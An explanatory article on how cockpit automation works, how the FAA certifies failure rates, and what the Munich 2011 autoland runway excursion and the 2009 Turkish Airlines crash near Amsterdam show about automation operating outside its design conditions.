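# Cockpit automation and the limits of the conditions it was built for

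## What cockpit automation does and the conditions it is built for

Cockpit automation is the equipment that flies, navigates and monitors an aircraft in place of its pilots. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation in general as a device or system that carries out on its own a function that a human used to perform. In an airliner, automation is in use for most of the flight, from soon after take-off until a few minutes before landing. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a student paper from the US Air Force's staff college, Olson (2001) writes that automation has made flying more precise and economical and has made the navigator and flight engineer unnecessary. Olson also reports that crews made fewer wrong control movements but more often failed to step in when they should have.

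Cockpit automation's good record comes mostly from flights where the sensors worked, the designers had allowed for the weather, and the crew did roughly what the designers expected. How well it performs in other conditions depends on how it works.

### The layers

The oldest layer is the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces to reach or hold a target such as a heading, an altitude, a rate of climb or a radio beam leading to the runway. It is a feedback loop that measures the present value, compares it with the target and corrects the difference. The autothrottle (Airbus calls it autothrust) does the same for the engines, setting thrust to hold a speed or to deliver a fixed amount, such as climb power or idle. The two loops depend on each other. If the autopilot raises the nose and the engines stay at idle, the aircraft slows down.

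The flight management system is a computer that stores the route with its altitudes and speeds and feeds targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. Pilots type the route in on a keypad. For short-term instructions, such as a new heading from air traffic control, they use knobs and buttons on the mode control panel below the windscreen. Olson describes the pilot's job in such a cockpit as supervisory control, which means planning what the automation should do, instructing it, watching the result and intervening if the result is wrong.

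In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers link the pilot's stick to the control surfaces, even when the autopilot is off. They turn the stick's electrical signals into surface movements using a set of rules called the control law. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) quotes Terry Lutz, an Airbus test pilot, who explains that moving the stick sets how fast the nose rises or the wings roll, and that the aircraft holds the attitude it has reached when the pilot releases the stick. The wings will stay level even if an engine fails during take-off at maximum weight. The control law also includes envelope protection, which resists or prevents inputs that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes in which it can fly safely. When the computers lose data they need, they switch from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law, which is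 simpler and has fewer protections.

Warning systems are the last layer. Some warn of a single danger, such as a stall (loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), nearby terrain or another aircraft. Central displays, called ECAM on Airbus aircraft and EICAS on Boeings, show the state of engines and systems and list faults. They work best with one fault at a time. *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, cites the engine break-up on an Airbus A380 after take-off from Singapore in 2010 as a case where messages that are normally easy to understand can overwhelm a crew.

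### Modes, and how a crew can tell which one is active

A mode is a setting that determines the automation's target and how the automation meets it. In a descent in vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate, say 1,000 feet per minute, while the autothrottle adjusts thrust to keep the speed. In the mode that Airbus calls open descent, thrust goes to idle and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the rate of descent is whatever results. The two modes can feel much alike to the pilots, but the difference matters close to the ground because in open descent the engines are at idle and take time to build thrust. At a meeting that Rosenkrans reported on, Helena Reidemar, then director of human factors at the US pilots' union, described two airlines that flew the Airbus A330 but had different limits on open descent. One prohibited it below 1,000 feet and the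 other below 500.

The same input can also mean different things in different modes. Olson writes that before an Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Strasbourg in January 1992, the crew tried to program a glide path of about 3 degrees. In the active mode, their entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. A 3-degree path needs roughly 700 feet per minute at a typical approach speed, so the aircraft descended more than four times as steeply as the crew intended. Mode confusion is a crew's false belief about which mode is active or what that mode will do.

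Pilots select many modes by hand, but others engage automatically. As a climbing aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot switches from a climb mode to one that captures the altitude, then to one that holds it. Before landing, the crew arms an approach mode, which locks on to the runway's radio beams once the receivers pick them up. It can lock on to the wrong signal. SKYbrary describes a 2012 approach to Paris in which an Airbus A340 captured a false lobe of the beam that marks the descent path, and the crew nearly lost control. Automation can also drop out of a mode after a failure or at a limit. Pilots call this a mode reversion, and it tends to happen when they are already busy.

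The crew learns which modes are active mainly from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations along the top of the main flight display that covers thrust, vertical path and lateral path. A box appears around a new entry for a few seconds, but nothing forces the pilots to look at it. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the indications they expect to change and miss the rest. In some flight management computers, for example, selecting a different landing runway deletes all the altitude restrictions already entered, and pilots often fail to notice because they had no reason to check. Many training programs therefore teach a four-step routine, which SKYbrary lists as confirm, activate, monitor and intervene.

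On Boeing airliners, the thrust levers move as the autothrottle works, so pilots can also feel thrust changes by resting a hand on them. Airbus levers stay in a fixed notch while the computers vary the thrust, so pilots have to read the instruments instead.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing also disagree about whether the pilot or the computers should have final authority at the edge of the flight envelope. In normal law, an Airbus has hard limits. Even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, the computers keep the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, below a set maximum. They also limit bank to 67 degrees and, with the flaps up, load to 2.5 times gravity. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, the 777 and 787, have soft limits. Past 35 degrees of bank, or close to a stall, the controls become heavier, but a pilot who applies more force can go further.

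The case for hard limits is clearest when a pilot must climb immediately to avoid a mountain. The pilot can pull all the way back at once, without feeling for the edge of a stall, and get close to the best climb the wing can safely give. An average pilot on a bad day can do this as well as a test pilot. Boeing favors soft limits, which the pilot can override, because designers cannot foresee every situation. A pilot may one day need to overstress the airframe to avoid hitting something, and only the person on board can judge that. Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors, since a false angle of attack reading can make the protection work against a pilot who is right. Defenders of hard limits reply that soft limits rely on a startled person judging correctly within seconds.

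In April 1994 an Airbus A300-600, an older kind of aircraft, was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed it down, and its design at the time did not let them override it by force on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost to the vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Olson concludes that if pilots cannot override the automation, they or its designers must understand beforehand what each selection will lead to, which may be impossible. The crash is a strong argument for letting a pilot overpower an autopilot, but a weaker one against Airbus's later hard limits, because the crew were struggling against a mode they had not meant to select, and envelope protection might well have prevented the stall.

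### The operating envelope

All the conditions under which a system was designed and approved to work make up its operating envelope. It is wider than the flight envelope. An aircraft can be at a perfectly safe speed and height while its automation is outside the conditions it was made for, because a sensor is wrong or the crew has misread a mode. (Rules for machine learning and driver assistance require a formal, written version, the operational design domain.)

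An operating envelope rests on four kinds of assumptions, and those about the environment are the most explicit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The circular calls for equipment to work throughout the normal operating envelope in the flight manual, and in the turbulence, lightning, precipitation and radio fields that an aircraft can reasonably be expected to encounter. It limits the severity of those conditions to levels established by certification standards and precedent.

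Cockpit automation relies on accurate sensor data. Designers fit duplicate sensors and compare their readings, which works well when one instrument fails but poorly when a single cause affects several in the same way. Assumptions about mode are usually unstated. The system pursues whatever target is selected, and its designers assume that somebody meant to select it.

Where a safety case relies on pilots to notice a failure and act, the FAA requires the manufacturer to verify that the indication appears, that pilots will recognize it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers do this with pilots and human factors specialists, sometimes in a simulator, and are meant to consider what happens if the pilots act late or not at all. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If the cues are recognizable and the workload is not excessive,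 the analysis may count the correct action as "satisfactorily accomplished", which means the calculation assumes that pilots always act correctly.

### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's scheme limits how often a failure may happen according to how severe it would be. It defines a "failure condition" as the effect on the aircraft and its occupants, whatever combination of faults caused it.

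| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Upper limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

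The one-in-a-billion standard allows a catastrophic failure no more than once per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have one about every 330 years. A separate rule forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

British regulators set the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition while certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that all hazards together stayed below this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still warns that meeting the limit is not enough if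 experience indicates that the failure can occur.

No manufacturer can test for a billion hours, so manufacturers calculate the failure rate by multiplying the probabilities of individual faults. Suppose a hidden fault is present one-thousandth of the time, and the aircraft is lost only if a second fault, with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, occurs while the first is present. The combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour if the faults are independent. The calculation isn't valid if one fluid leak can disable both parts.

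The inputs to the analysis can be uncertain too. The FAA's table of accepted values gives two figures for the chance of meeting a condition that requires a stall warning, 10⁻² per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10⁻⁶ from a Dutch research report, which differ by a factor of 2,500. The table has no accepted data for icing worse than the aircraft is certified for, and a manufacturer must justify using a probability below 1. The analysis also generally doesn't have to combine a single failure with conditions that are extremely remote or outside the normal flight envelope.

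An example with purely illustrative numbers shows how much can hang on this. Let a system fail catastrophically once in 10⁹ hours inside its operating envelope. Let it spend one hour in 100,000 outside, and let the chance of catastrophic failure in such an hour be one in ten. The overall probability per flight hour is then

(1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The system is a thousand times less safe than its certified figure, and 99.9 percent of the risk comes from time spent outside the envelope. Halving that time would halve the risk, while making the system ten times more reliable inside the envelope would barely change it. If crews rescued nine out of ten of the failures outside, the total risk would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the standard. At the original one-in-ten chance of failure, the time outside would have to shrink to one hour in 100 million to contribute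 no more risk than the time inside.

Real aircraft have evidently been safer than the example implies. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because, combined with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, they have kept safety in service acceptable. Presumably most systems leave their envelopes less often than in the example, or fail less severely when they do.

### What is left for the pilot

The pilot matters most outside the envelope, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the pilot may be poorly prepared to take over then. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who consider the operator unreliable and try to remove them still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator must watch a system that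 almost never fails, which people can do attentively for only about half an hour, and take over when it fails. By then, the operator's manual skill has faded from lack of practice, and they have not developed a sense of the current situation. Something is probably wrong with the process too, so the job requires more skill than usual. Automatic control can also hide a problem by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

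In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and Honeywell, defined four terms that help describe how people's use of automation goes wrong. "Use" is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. "Misuse" is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would help, and false alarms commonly cause it. When a danger is rare, even an alarm that seldom goes off falsely can produce more false alarms than true ones. As an illustration, if a danger arises on one flight in 10,000 and an otherwise perfect alarm goes off falsely on one in 1,000, about ten alarms in eleven are false, and crews will learn to ignore it. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse,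 so the fault may lie outside the cockpit as well as in it.

Ideally, people's trust in automation would be calibrated, meaning that they would rely on a system according to how reliable it is in the current conditions, not on average. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Experience alone is a poor way to calibrate trust. If, for illustration, one flight hour in 100,000 falls outside the conditions the automation was built for, a pilot who retires after 15,000 hours will have spent about nine minutes in such conditions. The pilot will have seen the automation work the rest of the time,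 and so has to learn where its limits are from training, or from something in the cockpit that shows when the aircraft has reached them.

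## The automatic landing at Munich in 2011

Singapore Airlines flight 327, a Boeing 777-300ER from Manchester, landed automatically at Munich on 3 November 2011 and veered off the left side of the runway. It then swung back across the runway and came to rest in the grass on the right. None of the 147 passengers and 15 crew was injured. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2018), found no fault in the aircraft. The autopilot had followed a radio beam, as its designers intended, but another aircraft had distorted the beam. Airports have procedures to prevent this in bad weather, but those at Munich were no longer in force because the weather had improved.

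### Landing on a radio beam

An instrument landing system consists of two transmitters on the ground and receivers in the aircraft. One transmitter, the localizer, gives sideways guidance. Its antennas stand in a row beyond the far end of the runway and transmit a signal carrying two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. The 90-hertz tone is stronger to the left of the runway's centerline, as seen from the arriving aircraft, and the 150-hertz tone is stronger to the right. On the centerline they are equal. The receiver measures the difference between them, which near the centerline is proportional to the aircraft's angle from it. The glideslope transmitter, beside the near end of the runway, gives vertical guidance in the same way, usually for a path that descends at 3 degrees.

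In an ordinary (category I) approach, the crew follow the beams down to a decision height of 200 feet or more. They land by eye if they can see the runway and climb away if they can't. Categories II and III allow lower decision heights, or none, and in the thickest fog the autopilot has to make the landing. The crew have to supervise an airliner's automatic landing system, whereas the emergency systems in some light aircraft land without a pilot's help.

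On the 777, the autopilot enters flare mode about 50 feet above the runway and eases the aircraft out of its descent, while the thrust levers move back to idle. At about 2 feet, rollout mode becomes active. After touchdown, the autopilot still depends on the localizer beam, which it follows along the runway using the rudder and the nose wheel.

Because the localizer measures an angle, a small error can mean a large distance. The antennas at Munich stood about 1,000 meters beyond the end of a 4,000-meter runway. The 777 touched down about 4,600 meters from them, where an error of 0.4 degrees shifts the apparent centerline by 32 meters, which is more than the 30 meters between the real centerline and the edge of the runway.

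### How an aircraft can bend the beam

The localizer antennas radiate the left-or-right part of the signal so that it cancels out along the centerline and quickly grows stronger to either side. If a metal surface reflects some of it toward an aircraft on the centerline, the receiver adds the reflection to the direct signal and indicates that the aircraft is off the centerline when it isn't. Engineers call this multipath. Any large aircraft near the antennas can cause it accidentally, and one taking off usually flies over them.

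Airports therefore mark out two zones. In the critical area, close to each antenna, a vehicle or aircraft will probably disturb the signal too much for anyone to use it. In the sensitive area, which extends further, traffic may disturb the signal too much for an automatic landing. When low-visibility procedures are in force, controllers keep traffic out of these zones and leave more space between aircraft using the runway. According to the BFU, German rules required the procedures when pilots could see no more than 600 meters along the runway or the cloud base was down to 200 feet. Once an arriving aircraft was within 2 nautical miles of the runway, no other aircraft was to be where it could distort the beams. Under guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a departing aircraft should also have passed the localizer antennas before the next arrival descends to 200 feet.

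The extra spacing reduces the number of flights an airport can handle, so controllers drop it when visibility improves. European guidance accepts brief distortions of the beam in category I operations. That is reasonable if a pilot is watching the runway and flying by hand below 200 feet, but an autopilot will keep following the distorted beam.

### The approach

Munich had fog that morning, and the airport ran low-visibility operations until about 11:00. An hour later, the visibility was 2,000 meters and the cloud base 300 feet, good enough for a category I approach and a manual landing. The captain took over from the copilot, as the airline required in such weather, and chose to land automatically. Singapore Airlines recommended this whenever the cloud base was 500 feet or lower or the visibility was 2,000 meters or less, regardless of conditions on the ground.

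The crew knew that the full protections were not in force. Their manuals told them to guard the controls and be ready to disconnect the autopilot, but differed on when the critical areas were protected. According to the training manual, the areas were unprotected only when the weather was better than an 800-foot ceiling or 2 miles' visibility, which implied that Munich's were protected. According to the operations manual, they were unprotected whenever low-visibility procedures were not in effect. The zones on the ground were in fact still clear, but controllers had stopped applying the extra spacing for departures.

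The crew did not tell air traffic control about the automatic landing. The tower controller had a backlog of departures from the foggy morning and was using the smallest separation that category I rules allowed. When the 777 was 2.9 nautical miles from the runway, a BAe 146-RJ85, a small four-engined airliner, taxied onto it from an intersection partway along and began its take-off about 20 seconds later. It started late and climbed slowly, so it was lower in front of the localizer antennas than earlier departures had been and disturbed the signal much more.

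### The last seconds

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:09:02 | At about 110 feet, the 777's receivers begin to pick up an irregular localizer signal. |
| 12:09:09 | The 777 crosses the start of the runway at 50 feet. The RJ85 has not yet passed the far end. |
| 12:09:10 | The false deviation begins to grow steadily. The autopilot steers left. |
| 12:09:16 | The left main wheels touch down at 132 knots, with the aircraft banked 3.5 degrees to the left. |
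| 12:09:18 | The captain begins to press the right rudder pedal, without effect. |
| 12:09:23 | The copilot presses too. The aircraft leaves the runway at 123 knots. |
| 12:09:26 | The autopilot disengages, and the aircraft turns sharply right. |
| 12:09:51 | The aircraft stops on the grass on the other side. |

The aircraft had three localizer receivers, but all three picked up the same false signal, so comparing them did not reveal the error. Monitors on the ground did not register a fault either, because the disturbance was too short. The 777's autopilot also has an interference monitor. If the monitor detects a disturbed beam, the autopilot ignores the beam and holds the aircraft's attitude using inertial sensors, which need no outside signal. At Munich the autopilot still followed the beam, perhaps because a beam that swings smoothly can look like the aircraft itself drifting.

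The crew noticed at about 30 feet that something was wrong. The captain had prepared for an automatic go-around, which a pilot starts by pressing a switch on the thrust levers. The switches stop working once the computers register that the aircraft is on the ground, which requires a calculated landing gear height of less than 2 feet and weight on at least one main gear. Sounds on the cockpit recording suggest that the captain pressed the switch just as the left wheels touched down, though the BFU does not treat them as proof. He called out "okay, flaps twenty," the flap setting for a go-around, but the automatic go-around did not start.

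The crew could still have gone around by hand. Pushing the thrust levers forward would have added power, retracted the spoilers (panels on the wings that rise after touchdown) and switched off the automatic brakes. The captain instead retracted the spoilers with the spoiler lever, and the copilot did not move the flaps. They said later that they had considered a manual go-around from the ground much more dangerous than staying on it.

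All this time, the autopilot was steering left. Unlike the A300 crew at Nagoya, the pilots could overpower it, but only by pushing hard enough on the pedals to disconnect it. By the time they did, the aircraft was on the grass with its rudder fully to the right, so it turned about 40 degrees and crossed the runway.

FlightGlobal has noted a parallel with the Emirates 777 accident at Dubai in August 2016, when the wheels also touched the runway before the crew tried to go around, and the same logic had disabled the switches. The logic presumably exists to stop an accidental press from applying full power during a landing roll, but pilots need to know that the switches do nothing once the wheels have touched down.

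### What the crew could not see

The 777 was well inside its flight envelope when the beam moved. Its receivers worked, the crew had deliberately selected the landing mode, and the autopilot tracked the signal it received. The automatic landing also required enough space between it and the preceding take-off, and this condition was not met. The crew knew that the space was not guaranteed, but no instrument showed whether they had it or whether the beam was accurate.

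The controller knew where the RJ85 was but not that the 777 would land automatically. The German air navigation service told the investigators that the controller would have held the RJ85 back had they known. The service said this in hindsight, but the BFU notes that returning to low-visibility procedures would have taken little effort, since waiting aircraft were still stopping further back from the runway.

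The BFU lists the crew's decision to land automatically among the immediate causes, but it calls the decision understandable and identifies the airline's recommendation as the systemic cause. This seems fair, because crews who followed the recommendation would use the autopilot in the same weather in which controllers might already have relaxed the spacing that an automatic landing needs.

Despite the distorted beam, the captain might have kept the aircraft on the runway if he had disconnected the autopilot at once. *Flight below lowest safe altitude involving Boeing 747, N416MC* (2017), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a case at Sydney in August 2015 in which a departing Airbus A330 disturbed the localizer while a Boeing 787 was landing automatically. The 787's crew had not told controllers about the automatic landing either, but they expected trouble, disconnected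 the autopilot immediately and landed by hand. They had clear weather and noticed the disturbance at about 100 feet, while the Munich crew had perhaps a third of that height left.

### Telling the controller

The BFU concluded that telling air traffic control about an automatic landing should become a worldwide standard whenever low-visibility procedures are not in force. Singapore Airlines gave its crews more guidance on going around after touchdown. It also added simulator training for go-arounds after the switches have stopped working and for localizer deviations below 50 feet.

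Airlines need to make some automatic landings in good visibility because pilots need recent practice and the equipment needs regular use to keep its certification, as Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority explains in *Conduct of practice autoland operations* (2024). The circular advises crews to tell controllers before the approach, to assume that the critical area will not be protected, and to guard the control wheel, pedals and thrust levers all the way down. Australian controllers who have been told don't have to keep the area clear, but they must tell the crew that they are not protecting it. The FAA order on the *Precision Approach Critical Area* requires American controllers to give a similar warning.

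The weather that triggers protection, and the traffic it covers, also differ from country to country.

| Rules | When protection applies | What controllers keep away |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, at the time of the Munich landing | Visibility along the runway of 600 m or less, or cloud base at 200 ft | Any aircraft that could distort the beams, including departures, once the arrival is within 2 nautical miles |
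| Australia | Ceiling of 600 ft or less, or visibility of 2,000 m or less | Aircraft entering the critical areas, once the arrival is within about 4 nautical miles |
| United States | Ceiling below 800 ft, or visibility below 2 miles | Vehicles and taxiing aircraft, but not necessarily an earlier departure or arrival |

Under American rules, Munich's weather would have required controllers to protect the critical area, but the RJ85 could still have taken off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2022) describes a similar event at Chicago on 21 June 2018. A China Airlines Boeing 747 freighter was landing automatically under a 600-foot overcast. Controllers were protecting the critical area, but a regional jet had just taken off ahead. The 747 drifted left, touched down with its left wheels beside the runway, ran through the grass and damaged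 a windsock before climbing away. It landed safely about 20 minutes later.

An FAA engineer modeled the reflections and was 90 percent confident that the departing jet had caused the false signal. The model could not handle an aircraft directly above the antennas, so the engineer placed the jet 2,800 feet from them. In July 2021 the FAA issued a safety alert, *Air Traffic Control (ATC) Notification and Pilot Awareness*, which encourages airlines to have crews announce automatic landings. It cites a landing in the summer of 2018, evidently the one at Chicago, that the crew had not announced. It also warns that aircraft landing or taking off ahead can disturb the signal even while controllers are protecting the critical area.

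Announcing an automatic landing can even give a crew false confidence. On 10 September 2025, a Boeing 767 freighter was approaching Sydney when two Airbus A380s taxied, one after the other, in front of the glideslope antenna. The ATSB reports in *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU near Sydney Airport* (2026) that the crew had told controllers about a practice automatic landing. The first officer and a relief pilot thought this meant that the critical area would be clear, and the captain thought it would be clear because of the weather. All three were wrong, and the tower controller, who would have corrected them, had not yet taken over the flight. Protection would probably not have helped, since the disturbance began when the 767 was more than 15 nautical miles out and the Australian rule protects the area only when an aircraft is within about 4.

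This time the autopilot did detect the interference. It stopped following the beam and held a steady attitude with the nose about 2 degrees down. The cockpit gave no direct indication of the change for 15 seconds. The crew then saw the warnings, but left the autopilot engaged for about another minute while they discussed a different type of approach. The aircraft was descending at about 1,650 feet per minute and 1,000 feet below the proper path when they leveled off. They then let it sink another 150 feet before going around.

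The airline now requires a go-around if the glideslope fails. Boeing plans to update the 767's software in 2027, though it says the update is not a direct response to this incident. The update will limit how steeply the aircraft can descend in this condition and, if the condition persists, disconnect the autopilot at heights above 500 feet. After the airline asked its pilots to report glideslope interference, they reported nine more suspected cases on the same runway between November 2025 and March 2026. The ATSB found that in each case an aircraft had been waiting at the same holding point inside the critical area or moving from there onto the runway.

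## Autothrottles that stopped holding speed: Amsterdam 2009 and San Francisco 2013

In two accidents involving mode confusion, crews approaching a runway relied on an autothrottle that was switched on but no longer holding their speed. Near Amsterdam in February 2009, a false height reading caused the autothrottle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 to cut the thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. At San Francisco in July 2013, the autothrottle of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 worked as designed, but it was in a mode that leaves the thrust to the pilot, and the pilot flying expected it to maintain the speed.

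### A landing mode at 2,000 feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 left Istanbul for Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 with 128 passengers and seven crew. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, was instructing a copilot who had come from the air force and was on his 17th airline flight under supervision. The copilot was flying. A third pilot sat behind them as a safety pilot, to point out anything they missed.

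The 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The left one supplies the captain's display and left autopilot, and the right one supplies the copilot's display and right autopilot. The single autothrottle on this aircraft used the left altimeter unless that altimeter marked its reading as unusable. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) calls this a relic of the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's instruments.

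The altimeter's computer labels each reading, and other systems use any reading labeled as normal. That morning the left altimeter gave a height of -8 feet and labeled it normal. A 737 on the ground reads between -2 and -6 feet, so -8 cannot be a true height. But it is within the range the design allows, which is -20 to 2,500 feet. In a statement a week after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board (2009) said the reading had jumped from 1,950 feet to -8. No aircraft can lose that much height in an instant, but nothing in the system rejected the new value.

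Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called retard flare and closes the thrust levers as the nose comes up. The computers infer a landing from four conditions: the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is in a mode that holds a speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to capture one.

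An air traffic controller had kept the 737 at 2,000 feet and turned it toward the runway late, so it joined the localizer beam only 5.5 nautical miles out and about 170 feet above the glide path. Dutch controllers used short turns like this for more than half of approaches to that runway, although their rules required them to offer the turn to the crew first and to clear the aircraft to a lower altitude. While the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet, the fourth condition was not met, so the autothrottle stayed out of its landing mode. To reach the glide path from above, the crew selected vertical speed mode and a descent of 1,400 feet per minute. This met the fourth condition, and the autothrottle closed the thrust levers.

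The right autopilot had the correct height and kept flying the approach. Once the aircraft was on the glide path, the autopilot could keep it there only by raising the nose as the aircraft slowed.

| Local time | Height | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | The aircraft picks up the localizer, with the landing gear down and the flaps at 15. |
| By 10:24:23 | Leaving 2,000 ft | 168 knots | The crew select vertical speed mode. The autothrottle indication changes to RETARD, and the thrust goes to idle. |
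| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | The autopilot captures the glide path. |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 knots | The crew select flaps 40 and then a landing speed of 144 knots. |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | The speed drops below the selected value. |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 knots | The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column shortly before a stall, goes off. |

Simulator tests showed that the crew could still have recovered if they had applied full thrust as soon as the stall warning began. The copilot pushed the levers and the control column forward within a second. The captain called out that he was taking control, and the copilot probably let go of the levers when they were about halfway forward. The autothrottle, still in retard flare, pulled them back to idle. Boeing's stall recovery procedure did not tell pilots to disconnect the autothrottle first. One of the pilots disconnected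 it moments later, but nobody moved the levers forward again until nine seconds after the warning.

By then the wing had stalled, at a height of between 400 and 450 feet. Boeing's test flights indicate that a stalled 737-800 needs 500 to 800 feet to recover. The aircraft hit a field 1.5 kilometers short of the runway. Five passengers and four crew members, including all three pilots, died, and 120 people were injured.

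### What the pilots could see

The crew knew something was wrong with the left altimeter. During the descent they had heard the landing gear warning several times, once above 8,000 feet, because the false height made the aircraft appear to be landing with its wheels up. After the first warnings the captain remarked "radio altimeter." On the final approach, the safety pilot said they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed.

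The pilots had no way of knowing what this meant for the thrust. Neither the in-flight manuals nor the training courses explained that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter. Boeing's documentation for pilots described the right flight control computer, which had its own altimeter, as in control when the right autopilot was on, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that a fault on the left side didn't matter.

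The only direct sign of the autothrottle's mode was the word RETARD at the top of both pilots' displays. In vertical speed mode the displays should have read MCP SPD, meaning the autothrottle was holding the speed selected on the mode control panel. Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher whom the Board commissioned to write a separate study of the crew's behavior, points out in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) that the 737 displays the same word during an ordinary idle descent. In that case the autothrottle normally goes on to a mode that protects a minimum speed and allows pilots to push the levers forward. In retard flare it does neither, and pilots cannot tell from the word which of the two retard modes is active.

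For more than a minute, the crew also wanted idle thrust, because they had to descend and slow down at the same time, and the aircraft was doing both. The first sign of trouble was that the thrust did not rise again after they selected flaps 40, which add drag. Dekker calls this a non-event, and research on monitoring has found people are poor at noticing non-events, especially when they have no reason to expect one.

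The signs became much plainer in the last 24 seconds. The speed fell below the selected value, and the nose rose from its usual 5 degrees or less to about 10. At 126 knots, nine seconds before the stick shaker, the box around the speed reading turned amber and began to flash. All three pilots were working through the landing checklist, which they had begun late because joining the glide path from above had added to their work. They had lost more time when they armed the speed brakes, because the disagreement between the two altimeters lit an amber warning, and they moved the lever in and out of position for nine seconds before going on. The captain gave the last item, telling the cabin crew to sit down, to the safety pilot, whose main task was to catch what the others missed.

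### A known fault

The Board found 148 earlier false altimeter readings on this aircraft alone, in the 1,143 flights of the previous ten months. The flight data recorder, which held the last 25 hours of flying, showed two earlier approaches on which the autothrottle had gone into retard flare too soon. These took place on the two days before the crash, according to *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. Both crews landed safely. They did not enter the problem in the aircraft's technical log because it had not recurred on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground.

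Turkish Airlines had been complaining to Boeing about the altimeters since 2001. Its mechanics suspected that moisture was corroding the antennas. Between January 2008 and February 2009 they dealt with 235 reported faults on 52 aircraft, mostly by replacing or swapping parts and resetting the system. They also fitted gaskets to keep water out. Replacing an antenna often helped, but nobody found out why. The computer's self-test detected no fault, and the left computer passed it even after the accident. The airline, like others, considered the faults a maintenance problem and didn't tell its pilots about them.

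Boeing knew the fault could affect the autothrottle. In January 2004, after an airline asked about the manual, Boeing added an instruction to the guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure. If a radio altimeter was not working, they were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. That June, Boeing's Safety Review Board discussed two approaches on which a 737 had gone into retard flare at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, with false heights of -7 and -8 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, because it considered the failure very unlikely below 500 feet and thought pilots had enough warnings to step in. The FAA, whose representatives had a standing invitation to these meetings, also knew of the altimeter faults and did not treat them as a safety risk.

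After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to consider applying the 2004 instruction in flight as well. Boeing declined. It argued that an in-flight checklist has to start from a failure the crew can identify, and this one produced no alert. It also argued that the two altimeters back each other up, so giving up the autothrottle whenever one fails would deprive crews of working equipment. The first argument is sound for checklists, but it also means that crews had no dependable way to detect a failure that Boeing, in its 2004 assessment, had relied on them to handle. The second argument fails in this case because the right altimeter took over only if the left one signaled a fault. The Board thought Boeing should at least have sent pilots a bulletin in 2004.

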